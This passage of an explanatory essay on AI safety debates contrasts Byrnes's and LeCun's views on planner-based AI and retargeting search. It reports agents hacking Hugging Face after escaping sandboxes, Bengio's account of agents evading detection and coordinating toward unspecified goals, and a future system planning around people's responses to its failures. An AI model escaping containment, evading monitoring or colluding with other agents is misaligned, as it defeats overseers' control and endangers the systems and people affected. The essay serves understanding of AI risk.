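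The proposal assumes that the search is general, that its target is stored separately, and that the network has a concept close enough to the one people mean. It also needs tools that can find all three. The Sokoban experiment offers limited support because it changed how the agent would push its boxes but left its goal the same. The work on Leela's network didn't show that its look-ahead could be used for anything other than chess.

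Retargeting wouldn't end the dispute between Turner and his critics either. Engineers would have to connect the search to the network's concept of the user's wishes being fulfilled, rather than to its prediction that the user will say they are. Even if they chose the right concept, a strong search could still find situations that fit the network's version of it but not the user's. Separating the planner and evaluator from the start makes the search easy to locate, which Byrnes counts as an advantage even if nobody can interpret the numbers inside either part.

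### Whether people can fix failures as they appear

LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for engineers to make it safe along the way. At an event in Seoul on 12 October 2026, he called an AI takeover science fiction, according to the Korean news article *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets, and that an all-powerful system can't suddenly appear because progress comes step by step in many fields.

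LeCun and Bengio draw different lessons from recent incidents, such as the hacking of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes LeCun as saying, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, and called the incidents "totally preventable". Bengio wrote in September, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, that agents had tried to evade detection and had "coordinated toward goals nobody had specified".

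The incidents don't test LeCun's architecture, because they involved agents based on language models, which he wants to replace and which his slides describe as predicting actions without planning ahead. But a sandbox, like a guardrail, is a limit that people write in advance, and these sandboxes failed because their designers had overlooked something. Better engineering might have prevented that. LeCun's guardrails would also depend on what their designers anticipated, and they would have to hold against a system built to search for low-cost plans.

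Attempts to repair small systems have had mixed results. Labelling the planner's own runs fixed Bakshi and Bose's drawer-opening robot, but KataGo remained beatable after nine rounds of retraining. In both cases, the researchers could watch the failures and try again, and the system could not interfere with their work.

Byrnes doesn't want to rely on having that chance with a much more capable system. He argues that researchers should work out the intrinsic cost before they complete the rest of LeCun's design. Otherwise, they might learn how to build a powerful planner before anyone knows what it should minimize. If LeCun is right that progress will be gradual, researchers will find many of the mistakes in weaker versions first. They could still miss mistakes that appear only when a system can predict how people will respond to a failure and plan around that response.
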